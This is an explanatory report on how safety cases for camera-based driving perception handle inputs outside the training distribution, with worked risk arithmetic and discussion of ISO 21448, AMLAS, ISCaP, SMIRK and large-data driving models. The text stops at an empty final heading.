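# Safety cases for camera-based perception in road vehicles facing inputs outside their training distribution

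## Safety cases, camera perception and the inputs nobody modelled

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated limits. A driver assistance system steers and brakes, but a human must supervise it and remains responsible. Both get much of their information about the road from cameras. Neural networks identify objects, lanes, signs and free space in the images, a task called perception. Developers train these networks on labelled example images, and a network can fail on a scene that the examples did not represent.

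A developer who wants to put a vehicle with camera-based perception on public roads has to justify the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, and a safety-case approach is at its centre, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). But no developer can list every scene a vehicle will meet, so part of the risk lies in scenes the developer never considered.

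### Claim, argument, evidence, assumptions

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) takes its definitions from an international standard. A claim is a true-or-false statement that a well-defined property stays within limits, with a limit on how uncertain that may be. An assurance argument is a reasoned, auditable document that connects the claim to evidence and states its assumptions.

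A hypothetical company runs a shuttle on city streets by day, in dry weather, at up to 40 km/h. The claim in its safety case is that the shuttle will hit a stationary car less than once in ten million hours. The argument is that the shuttle can only hit the car if the detector misses it for long enough to delay the braking, that such long misses are rarer than the claim allows, and that the brakes work. The evidence consists of detector results on several thousand street images, simulated braking runs and the brake maker's test records. The assumptions are that the test images resemble the streets where the shuttle drives and that a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next more likely.

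If the shuttle comes up behind a trailer whose polished steel rear reflects the road, all the evidence remains true but no longer supports the claim, because both assumptions are false for this trailer. Most of the dispute over learned perception is about this kind of step from evidence to claim, and much less is about the test results.

Real safety cases are longer but have the same structure. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete one for the learned component of an emergency-braking system, which exists only in simulation and combines a camera with radar to stop for pedestrians on rural roads. The top requirement is that the system brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The detector must therefore identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports less than four seconds to a collision. To prevent unnecessary braking, the learned component must also reject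 input that does not resemble the training data, since braking hard for a traffic cone can itself kill someone. The case also sets numerical limits, including a maximum of 7 per cent of pedestrians missed within 50 metres.

### From an image to the brakes

Whether a ceiling of 7 per cent is too high for a function that protects lives depends on what happens after the detector.

In the common design, a camera delivers an image, or frame, several times a second as a grid of numbers. The detector, a trained network, converts each frame into a list of boxes, each with a class such as "car" or "pedestrian" and a confidence score, and software discards the boxes whose score is too low. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, estimates where each object is and how fast it moves, and keeps an object on the list for a while when the detector misses it. The planner uses that list to choose a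 path and a speed, and a controller turns the choice into steering and braking. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) writes the list as W + E, where W is the objects really present and E is the error. The vehicle's response therefore depends on the error as well as on the objects.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) calculates how many missed frames could cause a crash when a vehicle approaches a stationary car at 40 km/h, with ten frames a second. The tracker drops an object only after nine misses in a row, and the vehicle keeps braking until then. Once the track is dropped, the planner treats the road as empty and the vehicle accelerates. In the worst case, this starts 19.65 metres from the stationary car, when the vehicle has slowed to roughly 29 km/h. After 0.48 seconds, or five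 more frames, it is back at about 34 km/h with some 15.5 metres left, and it needs practically all of that distance to stop, even with its hardest braking. The vehicle therefore still stops if there are fewer than fourteen misses in a row, but may not if there are fourteen. The detector in this study used lidar, a laser scanner, but *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) applies the same nine and five frames to a camera detector.

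Everything now turns on whether misses come singly or in runs. Salay and colleagues treated them as independent. The approach lasts at most 55 frames, so with a chance p of a miss in each frame, the chance of at least fourteen misses is

P = Σ (from l = 14 to 55) C(55, l) · pˡ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ˡ

where C(55, l) counts the ways to pick l frames out of 55. Their detector missed the car ahead in about 5 per cent of frames. With an allowance for sampling error, the formula gives a bound of about 1 in 10,000 per approach. Suppose instead that whatever causes a miss lasts for the whole approach. The chance then equals the per-frame rate, which their bounds put near 7 per cent, and the result is some 700 times worse with the same detector and the same test data.

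Misses in successive frames are neither fully independent nor fully dependent, but for unusual objects they are close to fully dependent. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains that the chance of detecting an object depends mainly on features of the object and its surroundings, which barely change from one frame to the next. A reflective trailer, for example, is still reflective a tenth of a second later. In their discussion, Salay and colleagues restrict their independence assumption to typical cars and expect that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in all later frames too.

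Simulation supports the emphasis on runs of missed frames. Piazzoni and colleagues removed the real perception software from an open-source driving system and gave its planner lists of objects with controlled errors. When the vehicle followed another car to a red light, detecting the car in a higher share of frames helped only up to about 75 per cent. The length of the longest gap mattered far more, and with short enough gaps the vehicle avoided a collision even when it detected the car in few frames. Short interruptions can still be dangerous. In a test with a jaywalking pedestrian, the detector found the person in every frame, but the tracker kept losing the link between frames. Each detection then counted as a new object without a history, so the software could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and the vehicle did not brake. Piazzoni and colleagues compare this with a fatal crash of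 an experimental automated vehicle in March 2018.

A useful requirement on a detector therefore has to cover sequences. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* requires that, in 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image. Such a requirement can only be checked in testing, where someone has labelled the pedestrians. *TRIM* (2026), a study of monitoring for lidar detectors, points out that on the road the planner receives no sign that the detector has missed something.

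### Which inputs count as out of distribution

Every safety case is tied to an operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the roads, weather, light, speeds and traffic in which a system is designed to work. In practice, an ODD is a list of attributes. The one Salvi and colleagues wrote for their camera detector includes clear, partly cloudy, overcast and snowy weather; city streets and highways; and day, dusk and night, with two exclusions for poor visibility.

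An ODD describes the road, whereas an input is out of distribution (OOD) if it is unlike those that the training and test data represent. The two boundaries do not coincide. For example, the polished trailer is OOD even though it stands on a dry city street at noon, well inside the shuttle's ODD.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a distribution shift as a change in the joint distribution of the input X and the correct label Y between the data a developer used and the data the system encounters. The survey separates two forms. In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a car looks different in fog or against a low sun but is still a car. In semantic shift, the relation between input and label changes, typically because new classes appear. The survey's example is a classifier trained on cats and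 dogs that receives a picture of a fox. On the road, the equivalent might be an overturned boat or a person inside a parade costume.

For a safety case, changed appearance is easier to test than a new kind of object because the right answer is known. A developer can collect foggy images, or add fog to clear ones, and count the errors. If the object is of a new kind, the detector may have no correct class for it, and the developer would have to think of the object before testing it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* requires the detector to reject unfamiliar input. This rule prevents braking for a traffic cone, but it could also prevent braking for a pedestrian who looks unfamiliar.

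Changed appearance already causes trouble in vehicles on the road, even though it sounds like the milder problem. In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD, which relies on cameras alone. The agency suspects that in reduced visibility the software does not detect that its own performance has degraded and does not warn the driver properly. Its summary covers about 2.4 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, and in a letter it asks Tesla for more information on its design strategies and testing. Just Auto quotes the agency as saying that in several of the crashes FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The investigation has not settled the cause, but that description fits a long series of missed detections without warning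 better than a single missed frame.

### What it means to model the road coarsely

Developers can name the attributes of the driving environment that matter and estimate how often each occurs. Salay and colleagues suggest using weather bureau data for rain and visibility, and vehicle sales statistics for the colours and shapes of cars. Salvi and colleagues estimated how common different conditions are by counting how many images from a large driving set fell into each cluster of conditions.

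What nobody has is the distribution of the images themselves. Write o for a combination of attributes, say overcast, city street, daytime, and x for an image. The images that a vehicle meets follow

P(x) = Σ P(o) · P(x | o)

with the sum over all combinations o. The developer has rough values for P(o). Of P(x | o), the distribution of images within one combination, there are only samples, and "overcast, city street, daytime" covers every street, every vehicle and every object that someone might leave on the road. This is what "coarsely modelled" means: known attributes with rough frequencies, and an unknown distribution of images beneath them.

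Salvi and colleagues found that their detector was unreliable in one cluster of overcast daytime city images. They could not exclude the cluster by its labels without also losing good images that had the same labels, so they had to add measured brightness, contrast and clearness to the definition. This worked, but the method needs a cluster to exclude, so it cannot address a weakness that appears in no sample.

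An unmodelled input is one that falls under no scenario class, data sample or assumption used in the safety case. This category is narrower than OOD. For example, a developer with no foggy images has still modelled fog if the safety case says that the vehicle stops in fog and the developer has shown that it does. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* draws on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between decisions under risk, where the probabilities are known, and decisions under uncertainty, where they are not. Safety assurance aims to turn decisions under uncertainty into decisions under risk, which by definition it has not yet done for unmodelled inputs.

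### The risk, split in two

The ignorance can at least be given a place in the arithmetic. Take one hour of driving as the unit, and call an hour unmodelled if it contains at least one unmodelled input. Every hour is either modelled or unmodelled, so by the law of total probability the chance of harm in an hour is the chance of a modelled hour times the chance of harm in it, plus the same product for an unmodelled hour. Let u be the share of unmodelled hours, r_M the chance of harm per hour in modelled conditions and r_U the chance in unmodelled ones. Then the harm per hour is

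**h = (1 − u) r_M + u r_U**

Some illustrative numbers, chosen only to show the proportions: let the target for h be 10⁻⁷, one harmful event in ten million hours. Suppose that extensive testing supports r_M = 5 × 10⁻⁸, which uses up half the target, and that one hour in 10,000 is unmodelled, so u = 10⁻⁴. The second term may then be at most about 5 × 10⁻⁸, and

r_U ≤ (10⁻⁷ − 5 × 10⁻⁸) / 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁴

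or one harmful event in 2,000 unmodelled hours. That is a generous allowance, since the vehicle may do 10,000 times worse in unmodelled conditions than in modelled ones and still meet the target. But the developer has to show that it does no worse than that, in conditions that the developer has not described. If nothing at all is known about r_U, a cautious argument must set it to 1 and treat every unmodelled hour as a harmful one. Then u itself may be at most about 5 × 10⁻⁸, one hour in twenty million. With u still at 10⁻⁴, h would come out a thousand times over the target, and no improvement in r_M could help.

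The example of the stationary car shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Salay and colleagues split their scenes into ordinary and crowded ones. Crowded scenes made up at most 4.3 per cent of the total but contributed almost nine-tenths of the bound on dangerous misses. The detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower in crowded scenes than in ordinary ones, at 4.5 against 5.2 per cent. But because there were only 67 crowded test frames, the allowance for sampling error raised the 4.5 per cent to 11. Crowded scenes contributed so much to the bound because test data were scarce, and an unmodelled input has no test frames at all.

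Their argument also has a residual term, much like u r_U, for crashes outside every hazard on its list, but they give it no value in the worked example. They mention a possible basis for one, a US catalogue of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6 per cent. They note that this assumes data on crashes by human drivers carry over to automated ones. That is a strong assumption for perception, because a camera-based system can fail on inputs that seldom mislead people, such as the shiny rear of a trailer.

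The final figure of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ in that study is a bound per frame, so it is not as close to the target above as it looks. At 36,000 frames an hour, it becomes roughly 0.008 per hour. This bound covers one hazard and is deliberately pessimistic.

The two terms are also linked, so a low u alone is little evidence of safety. When a developer studies a new condition and adds it to the case, u falls, but r_U can rise because the hours that remain unmodelled may be stranger and more dangerous.

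The main approaches act on different parts of the formula:

- Describing the road environment and covering its hazards moves conditions from the unmodelled to the modelled side, which lowers u.
- Broader training data and generated scenes also lower u, and they lower r_U to the extent that the network copes better with things it was never trained on.
- Counting failures in operation estimates h as a whole, without separating the terms.
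- Mathematical bounds under distribution shift put a ceiling on r_U, for conditions that differ from the tested ones by no more than a stated amount.
- A runtime monitor, which checks during driving whether perception can still be trusted, lowers r_U if the vehicle slows or stops in time.
- A second sensor such as radar or lidar lowers r_U where it still works when the camera fails, while the case for cameras alone rests on making u and r_M small enough without one.
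- Staged release limits the number of hours that vehicles drive while u and r_U are still uncertain, and uses those hours to find what was missing from the model.

All of this treats u as a naturally occurring frequency. That does not work for physical adversarial objects (real items or paint patterns designed to make perception miss or misread something), because the person who places one on a road decides how often it appears.

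## The case for describing the road environment and covering its hazards

The developer partly controls the share of unmodelled hours, u, by choosing where and when the vehicle drives. A shuttle that keeps to twelve city streets in daylight and dry weather never encounters a motorway merge or a snowplough, so the developer doesn't have to model either. The images from those streets still vary endlessly, but there are far fewer ways to crash, such as hitting something in the shuttle's path or braking when nothing is there and being hit from behind.

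Supporters of careful description build on this difference. Engineers list the hazards and the conditions under which perception could cause each one, then write requirements, collect data and run tests for every entry. A gap can show up as an empty row in a table before anyone gets hurt. The method also works for dangers too rare to appear in driving records. Engineers can require the vehicle to cope with a child running out from behind an ice-cream van without waiting for that to happen. Supporters argue that if engineers do this thoroughly for a narrow enough ODD, inputs that no entry covers become so rare that u r_U fits within the risk target even with a pessimistic r_U.

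### Known and unknown scenarios

A system can cause harm even when nothing in it has broken. For example, the detector may miss a pedestrian against a low sun although the camera works and the software runs as written. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers this kind of harm, while the older ISO 26262 covers faults such as software bugs and failing hardware. In ISO 21448's terms, the low sun is a triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes a weakness in the function.

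The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them.

| | Dangerous behaviour | No dangerous behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Change the function or restrict its use, then test again | Keep the evidence that it is safe |
| Unknown | Search for such scenarios and estimate how likely the remaining ones are | Nothing to correct |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* outlines the process. Engineers specify the function, assess what harm it could do and look for triggering conditions. If the risk is too high, they modify the function and start again. During verification they test the known dangerous scenarios, and during validation they look for unknown ones and add any they find to the known set. Finally, they estimate how likely the vehicle is to meet a dangerous scenario they have not found, and either accept that risk or repeat the process.

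In the risk formula, the known dangerous scenarios contribute to (1 − u) r_M and the unknown ones mostly to u r_U. The match is imperfect because a known scenario can contain an unknown triggering condition. "Stationary vehicle ahead" includes the trailer with the polished steel rear, so a developer can count the trailer as modelled. Its danger then belongs in r_M, but the test images used to estimate r_M contained no such trailer. Broad scenario classes therefore make the estimated u small but leave the estimate of r_M poorly supported. Describing the environment lowers the real risk only to the extent that data and tests cover the variation within each class.

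ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to machine learning. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd explain what the categories mean for a trained network. A known triggering condition is an input that engineers know will reveal a weakness in the model. An unknown one is an input they did not consider in the training and test sets, perhaps because they thought a feature irrelevant or because the environment has since changed. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore adds work that ordinary software development lacks. Developers have to specify and check their data sets, derive safety requirements for the trained component, support those requirements with an assurance argument and plan measures for after release.

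ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks, so a developer can follow its whole process without considering a sticker designed to hide a stop sign.

### Six stages for a stop-sign detector

The standards leave each developer to decide how to collect the evidence and why it is enough. The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) provides much of the missing guidance. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using a camera-based stop-sign detector. The detector is an illustration, not a finished product, so the example has requirements but hardly any results.

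The work starts with the vehicle. Engineers decide how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles, for example by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They estimate how many signs it will pass, how many frames show each sign and how far away it must notice one to stop comfortably. From this they derive three requirements for the detector:

- It detects a stop sign on the planned path in 95 per cent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
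- It reports a stop sign that does not exist in less than 1 per cent of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

In the second stage, engineers translate these requirements into terms that suit a neural network. Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90 out of 1. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real and how well its boxes fit. Under a robustness requirement, the detector must also meet this threshold across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage.

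The translation loses information that matters for safety. An average over frames does not distinguish a detector that misses one frame in twenty of every sign from one that misses every frame of one sign in twenty. Both can satisfy the 95 per cent requirement, but only the second sends the vehicle through a junction without detecting the sign. AMLAS calls for a justification that the network's requirements preserve the meaning of the vehicle's requirements. In this example, the justification would also have to cover how the misses are distributed among signs.

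The third stage concerns data, which must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. In the example, the images come from Germany, so engineers remove those with signs that do not exist on British roads. They group rare wildlife warning signs into one class to balance the data. When they count the images for each condition on their written list, they find too few with heavy rain and make up the shortfall with synthetic ones.

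The data needed for complete coverage grows quickly as attributes are added to the same list. Its six attributes have three or four levels each, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and to meet the data requirement, the dataset must include samples of every viable one. One more attribute with four levels would raise the number of combinations to 6,912.

In the fourth stage, developers train many candidate networks, choose the one with the best trade-off between missing signs and detecting signs that aren't there, and record their reasons. The fifth stage is verification on data not used in development. Paterson and colleagues want these data to over-represent difficult cases, such as an obscured sign in fog and poor light. Mathematical proofs can supplement the tests by covering small changes to individual images. In the example, engineers increase simulated fog until the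 score falls below 0.90, then compare that fog level with what they expect on the road.

In the last stage, engineers install the network in the vehicle. The onboard computer may need a lighter software library that stores the network's numbers less precisely, so engineers repeat the tests on that computer. They also record their assumptions about the inputs the vehicle will meet and plan how to detect when those assumptions stop being true.

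Each stage fills in part of an argument diagram that breaks every claim into smaller claims and finally links them to evidence. An assessor can trace a requirement from the vehicle to a data set and a test result. But the top of the diagram depends on the assumption that the vehicle's safety process has already found the right requirements for the detector. Paterson and colleagues also write that showing that an ODD is complete is still a research problem, and that complete test coverage is unlikely for most real systems.

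### From a crash rate to a run of missed frames

ISCaP, the safety-case template that Salay and colleagues applied to the stationary car, supplies the step that AMLAS mostly takes as given. It connects a limit on crashes to a limit on a detector's errors. For each hazard, engineers define a driving situation in which a wrong action leads to a crash, together with all the sequences of perception errors that would cause that action. The probability of a crash by this route is a product:

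P(crash) = P(situation) × P(dangerous errors | situation) × P(crash | situation and errors)

For the stationary car, Salay and colleagues assumed that there was one at every junction and that junctions were 500 metres apart. The vehicle travels 1.11 metres per frame, so the first factor is 1.11/500, or about 0.0022 per frame. The second factor is the bound of roughly 1 in 10,000 from the missed-frame calculation. They cautiously set the third factor to 1. The safety case must separately show that no other sequence of errors could cause the crash, since otherwise the product would leave out part of the risk.

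Traffic data provide evidence for the first factor, detector tests for the second, and simulated driving for the third. If the developer retrains the network, only the detector's error rates need new tests, and the rest of the argument still holds. Engineers can also split the second factor by conditions such as rain or crowding. Salay and colleagues suggest finding these conditions with CV-HAZOP, a method in which engineers model each step of a computer-vision process and use guide words to ask how something could disturb it.

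The same reasoning applies to a pedestrian. The vehicle in that study drives at 40 km/h (11.11 m/s), receives ten frames a second and brakes at no more than 2.86 m/s². The other numbers in this example are invented. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and stops in the lane 40 metres ahead of the vehicle. The tracker reports a new object after three consecutive detections, and the brakes engage 0.3 seconds later.

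The stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 11.11² / (2 × 2.86) ≈ 21.6 metres

This leaves 18.4 metres before the brakes must take effect, which the vehicle covers in 16.6 frame intervals. Two intervals pass between the first and third detections, and the brakes need three more to take effect. That leaves 11.6, so the detector can miss the pedestrian in the first eleven frames and the vehicle will still stop in time. If it misses twelve, the vehicle hits the pedestrian at about 6 km/h, and if it misses sixteen, at about 19 km/h. The vehicle therefore avoids a collision only if the detector produces three detections in a row within the first fourteen frames.

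The result depends heavily on where the pedestrian appears. At 30 metres, the detector can miss at most two frames if the vehicle is to stop in time. Below about 27 metres, the vehicle cannot stop even if the detector never misses, so the developer would have to make it slow down beside parked vans or keep it off streets where people can appear that close. This is a strong argument for describing the environment in detail, because developers could not tell from a detector's average score that the vehicle's speed was the problem.

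A risk budget sets a numerical limit for the sequence requirement. Suppose the budget allows this hazard to cause one collision in 100 million hours, and the situation arises once in 1,000 hours. The detector can then fail in at most one encounter in 100,000. If misses are independent and affect 7 per cent of frames, it fails in about one encounter in 12,000, which exceeds the limit. At 3 per cent, it fails in fewer than two encounters in a million. A developer who could rely on independence would therefore need a detector that misses about 3 per cent of frames, which is a realistic goal.

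Some pedestrians may be hard to detect in every frame, and a developer can allow no more than one in 100,000 to be like this. To show that with 95 per cent confidence, the developer would need to test the detector on some 300,000 different, randomly chosen pedestrians without a failure, because zero failures among n pedestrians puts the failure rate below about 3/n. Extra frames of the same people do not add to the total. The published version of ISCaP uses the same formula for typical and unusual cars to estimate dangerous runs of misses from single misses. Salay and colleagues plan to allow separate formulas, but engineers would still need to know how common the unusual objects are.

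### A complete case in a small world

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg and colleagues applied all of AMLAS to SMIRK, a simulated emergency-braking system. They limited the ODD as much as they could, to a single-lane road through open fields with the sun overhead, a car speed of up to 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case contains 34 pieces of documentation and evidence.

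The hazard analysis helps explain why the detector is allowed to miss up to 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres. SMIRK is a driver assistance system, and Borg and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. They rate unnecessary braking as almost uncontrollable because the driver can do nothing about it. A developer could not use the same 7 per cent limit for an ADS, which has no driver to brake.

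All the images come from a simulator. The team ran 616 scenarios with each of eight pedestrian figures, varying walking speed, direction and distance, and 100 more with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. Each data set used different figures. The team trained the network on two men and a woman, and used another woman, a child and a male construction worker for the final verification. This is sensible because a detector that had only memorised its training figures would fail the test.

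The OOD component is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses each image and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unfamiliar, so the system does not brake. The results on the verification data were as follows.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With OOD component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
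| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections. With the OOD component, the system rejected every simple shape and met that limit, but it missed about eighteen times as many nearby pedestrians. The complete system also failed the written requirement that at most 1 per cent of sequences contain more than one miss. It passed the test on sequences only because the test allowed 3 per cent.

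The OOD component added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. The detector had recognised him in nearly all of these, but the autoencoder rejected him because he did not look enough like the three people in the training data. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it also treats that object as unfamiliar for the rest of the encounter, so one wrong rejection can cause a long run of misses. The requirement to reject unfamiliar input thus made SMIRK miss pedestrians, as the earlier analysis of its rules suggested it might, even in a world with only eight of them.

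For the system tests, the team identified 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position, movement and car speed. They chose 25 that together contain every pair of values at least once, a common way to limit the number of tests. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. SMIRK never braked for a simple shape in the 13 scenarios that contained one. Pairwise tests find problems that two attributes cause together, but they can miss a problem that occurs only when three are combined, such as a fast car, a child and a diagonal path.

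SMIRK shows that a small team can connect every requirement to data and test results and publish the whole chain for others to check. Outsiders can find the conflict between 1 and 3 per cent only because the team disclosed both figures. But SMIRK offers little evidence that describing the road environment makes u small on real roads. Borg and colleagues took the list of possible pedestrians from the simulator's catalogue, so the list is complete only for the simulator. A real rural road also has cyclists and people who have fallen. SMIRK is not designed to detect anyone sitting or lying down, but such people can still be on the road. Excluding a condition from the requirements lowers u only if the vehicle can recognise that condition and respond safely.

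### Apollo on a Dutch highway

*Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) documents an assessment of version 7.0 of Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, for a 3.4-kilometre stretch of the Dutch highway A270. The assessors described the stretch in detail, analysed the hazards and derived safety goals and requirements from them. Apollo fulfilled 38 of the 58 requirements at design level. The 20 it did not fulfil included most of those specific to machine learning.

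A design-level assessment checks whether the design provides for a requirement, so it gives no failure rate. A freely available version from 2022 is also limited evidence about commercial robotaxis today. The pattern is still informative because the design often lacked what a safety case would need for the learned parts, even though the road was short and the assessors could describe it closely. A good description can produce the right requirements, but the developer still has to build a system that meets them.

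### Coverage of a list that people wrote

Coverage is the number of tested combinations of conditions divided by the number of listed combinations, so it leaves out any condition that nobody thought to list. Suppose that a developer has tested all 1,728 listed combinations of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage, giving a coverage of 100 per cent. Those tests don't show how the detector would handle a sign with a film of ice that scatters the headlights. Adding ice to the list with four levels would cut the reported coverage to 25 per cent, although neither the detector nor the road had changed.

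This objection applies directly to u, because the formula requires a share of driving hours and coverage counts entries regardless of how often vehicles meet them. A developer could cover 99 per cent of the entries and omit one that occurs every morning. Weighting the known conditions can correct that mistake, but unlisted conditions still get no weight. Estimating the number of unseen scenario classes requires driving data and a statistical method.

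Independent review reduces the problem. Two formal inspections of SMIRK's documents, with reviewers from all the organisations involved, led the team to add requirements that the detector recognise pedestrians whatever their size and appearance. The first draft had left out these basic requirements even though the ODD was deliberately tiny, which shows how easily a competent team can overlook something. The people who write the list often also choose the training data and design the tests, so one oversight can affect all three.

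Burton and Herd accept much of this. Nobody can fully know the distribution of inputs, so the failure rate measured on test samples differs from the rate on the road by an unknown amount, which they call the assurance gap. They propose making this gap part of the safety case.

Burton and Herd supplement the main safety argument with confidence arguments, which set out the reasons for believing it. The developer has to justify each assumption, piece of evidence and step of reasoning in the main argument, state what remains uncertain and explain why that uncertainty is tolerable. To judge the uncertainty, they use a four-level scale from the economist Sheila Dow. The lowest level is chance in the world, and the next is statistical uncertainty, such as the margin of error on a detector's miss rate. The third is uncertainty about whether the evidence is complete and relevant, for example whether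 the test images represent the streets. The highest is doubt about whether anyone understands the structure of the problem. More images of the same kind narrow the margin of error but do not reduce uncertainty at the upper two levels.

Their example is a network that recognises pedestrians. The claim that the developer has defined the inputs well enough is uncertain at the top level, because nobody has a complete definition of what a pedestrian can look like. The claim that an OOD detector will catch unfamiliar inputs has the same weakness. Engineers cannot measure how well the detector catches them without first specifying what counts as unfamiliar, and such inputs are too rare to provide much test data.

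This reply makes a safety case more honest, but it does not put a number on u. Methods exist for calculating an overall confidence score, but Burton and Herd point out that the inputs are themselves uncertain and subjective. The people who write a confidence argument can also overlook the same conditions again. The argument is useful in practice because it shows an assessor which claims are weakest and gives grounds for refusing or restricting a system whose test results look excellent. Burton and Herd recommend simpler operating conditions where the uncertainty is too great, and continued observation after release. If observation contradicts an assumption, the developer may have to restrict the system or take it out of service until the argument holds again.

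One of their suggestions changes the system as well as its documentation. Since nobody can fully define a pedestrian, the developer can require the vehicle to detect every obstacle, human or not. An overturned boat or a person in a parade costume then falls under a scenario class even if nobody anticipated it, which reduces u. But r_M now has to cover obstacles of every possible appearance, and a list of known objects cannot provide the evidence for that. The developer needs either a network that can handle objects absent from its training data or a sensor that detects an obstacle without recognising it.

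## The case for broader training data and generated scenes

A network trained on enough driving might cope with a hazard that no engineer thought to list, such as an overturned boat, because its training data included wrecks, trailers and fallen loads and it learned to brake for large things in its lane. Waymo, Wayve, Tesla and Nvidia all build driving models in the hope that they will generalize in this way. Large and varied data makes fewer inputs unfamiliar, which lowers u, provided that the developer also tests the system on the new kinds of scene and uses the results in the safety case. It also makes failures on the remaining unfamiliar inputs milder, which lowers r_U.

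### What more data buys

Nvidia built the driving model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) with 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. If a vehicle meets a certain event once in ten million hours, a data set of that size has less than a 1 per cent chance of containing it. Tesla draws on its customers' cars, which supply the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, or about 4.4 million hours, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. That fleet would meet the same event every two or three days on average.

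Tesla cannot store all this driving, so software has to pick out the useful clips. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, by Tesla's head of AI (Elluswamy, 2025), explains that some of this software looks for particular situations, while some compares the driving network's predictions with what happened. The comparison can flag situations nobody thought to look for, such as a driver braking for a polished trailer when the network had predicted driving on. This method reveals nothing if the driver never had to react.

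It is harder to say how much the extra data helps. Nvidia trained a small version of its model on datasets of 100,000 to two million video clips. The model proposes six paths for the next six seconds, and the error is the average distance between the best of them and the path the human driver took. The error fell from 1.016 metres with 100,000 clips to 0.880 with 500,000, but only to 0.874 with two million. It may have levelled off partly because every run had the same number of training steps. The test set also covered driving in general, so the average does not show whether the model improved much on rare scenes.

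Pretraining adds experience from outside driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which one part combines camera, lidar and radar for fast reactions. Another part is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, which draws on Google's Gemini to interpret rare scenes from camera images. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on a road where the lane is clear. Software that only looked for free space would drive past, but the vision-language model can prompt the vehicle to turn round. The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one to imitate it. A safety case would need results for the smaller model on rare scenes, and Waymo's description contains none.

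Nvidia does report results for difficult scenes. Its model also starts from a pretrained vision-language model and writes a short explanation of the situation before planning a path. On a set of challenging recordings, the explanations reduced the path error from 0.994 to 0.868 metres. Nvidia then had the model drive in 75 simulated 20-second scenes, rebuilt from recorded drives in dense traffic. The model left the road in 11 per cent of them, compared with 17 per cent for a version without explanations. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error.

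Seventy-five scenes are too few for a safety claim. Even with no failures, the 3/n rule would only put the failure rate below 4 per cent. Nvidia also left out events in which the car strayed more than four metres from the recorded path, to avoid errors in the simulator's images. This could exclude a hard swerve around an unfamiliar object.

### Average and worst-case corruption

Image-corruption benchmarks test changed appearance rather than new objects. RoboBEV, a 2023 benchmark, applied random disturbances such as fog, darkness and blur to the input of detectors that combine images from several cameras into a map seen from above. In *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection* (2024), Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead searched each frame for the geometric distortion, colour shift or motion blur that, within fixed limits, most degraded each detector's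 performance. They tested ten such detectors. BEVDet's precision fell to zero, although it had held up well under random corruption. PolarFormer, which makes more use of geometric information, was the most robust.

Real cameras do not get a new worst-case setting for every frame, so a precision of zero overstates the danger from a knocked lens or a low sun. BEVDet also dates from 2021 and does not show how current products perform. But the result does show that a detector that performs well on average can still miss everything at some settings. A knocked camera stays out of position, so if it ended up at such a setting, the detector would miss everything in frame after frame.

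### How a world model produces a rare scene

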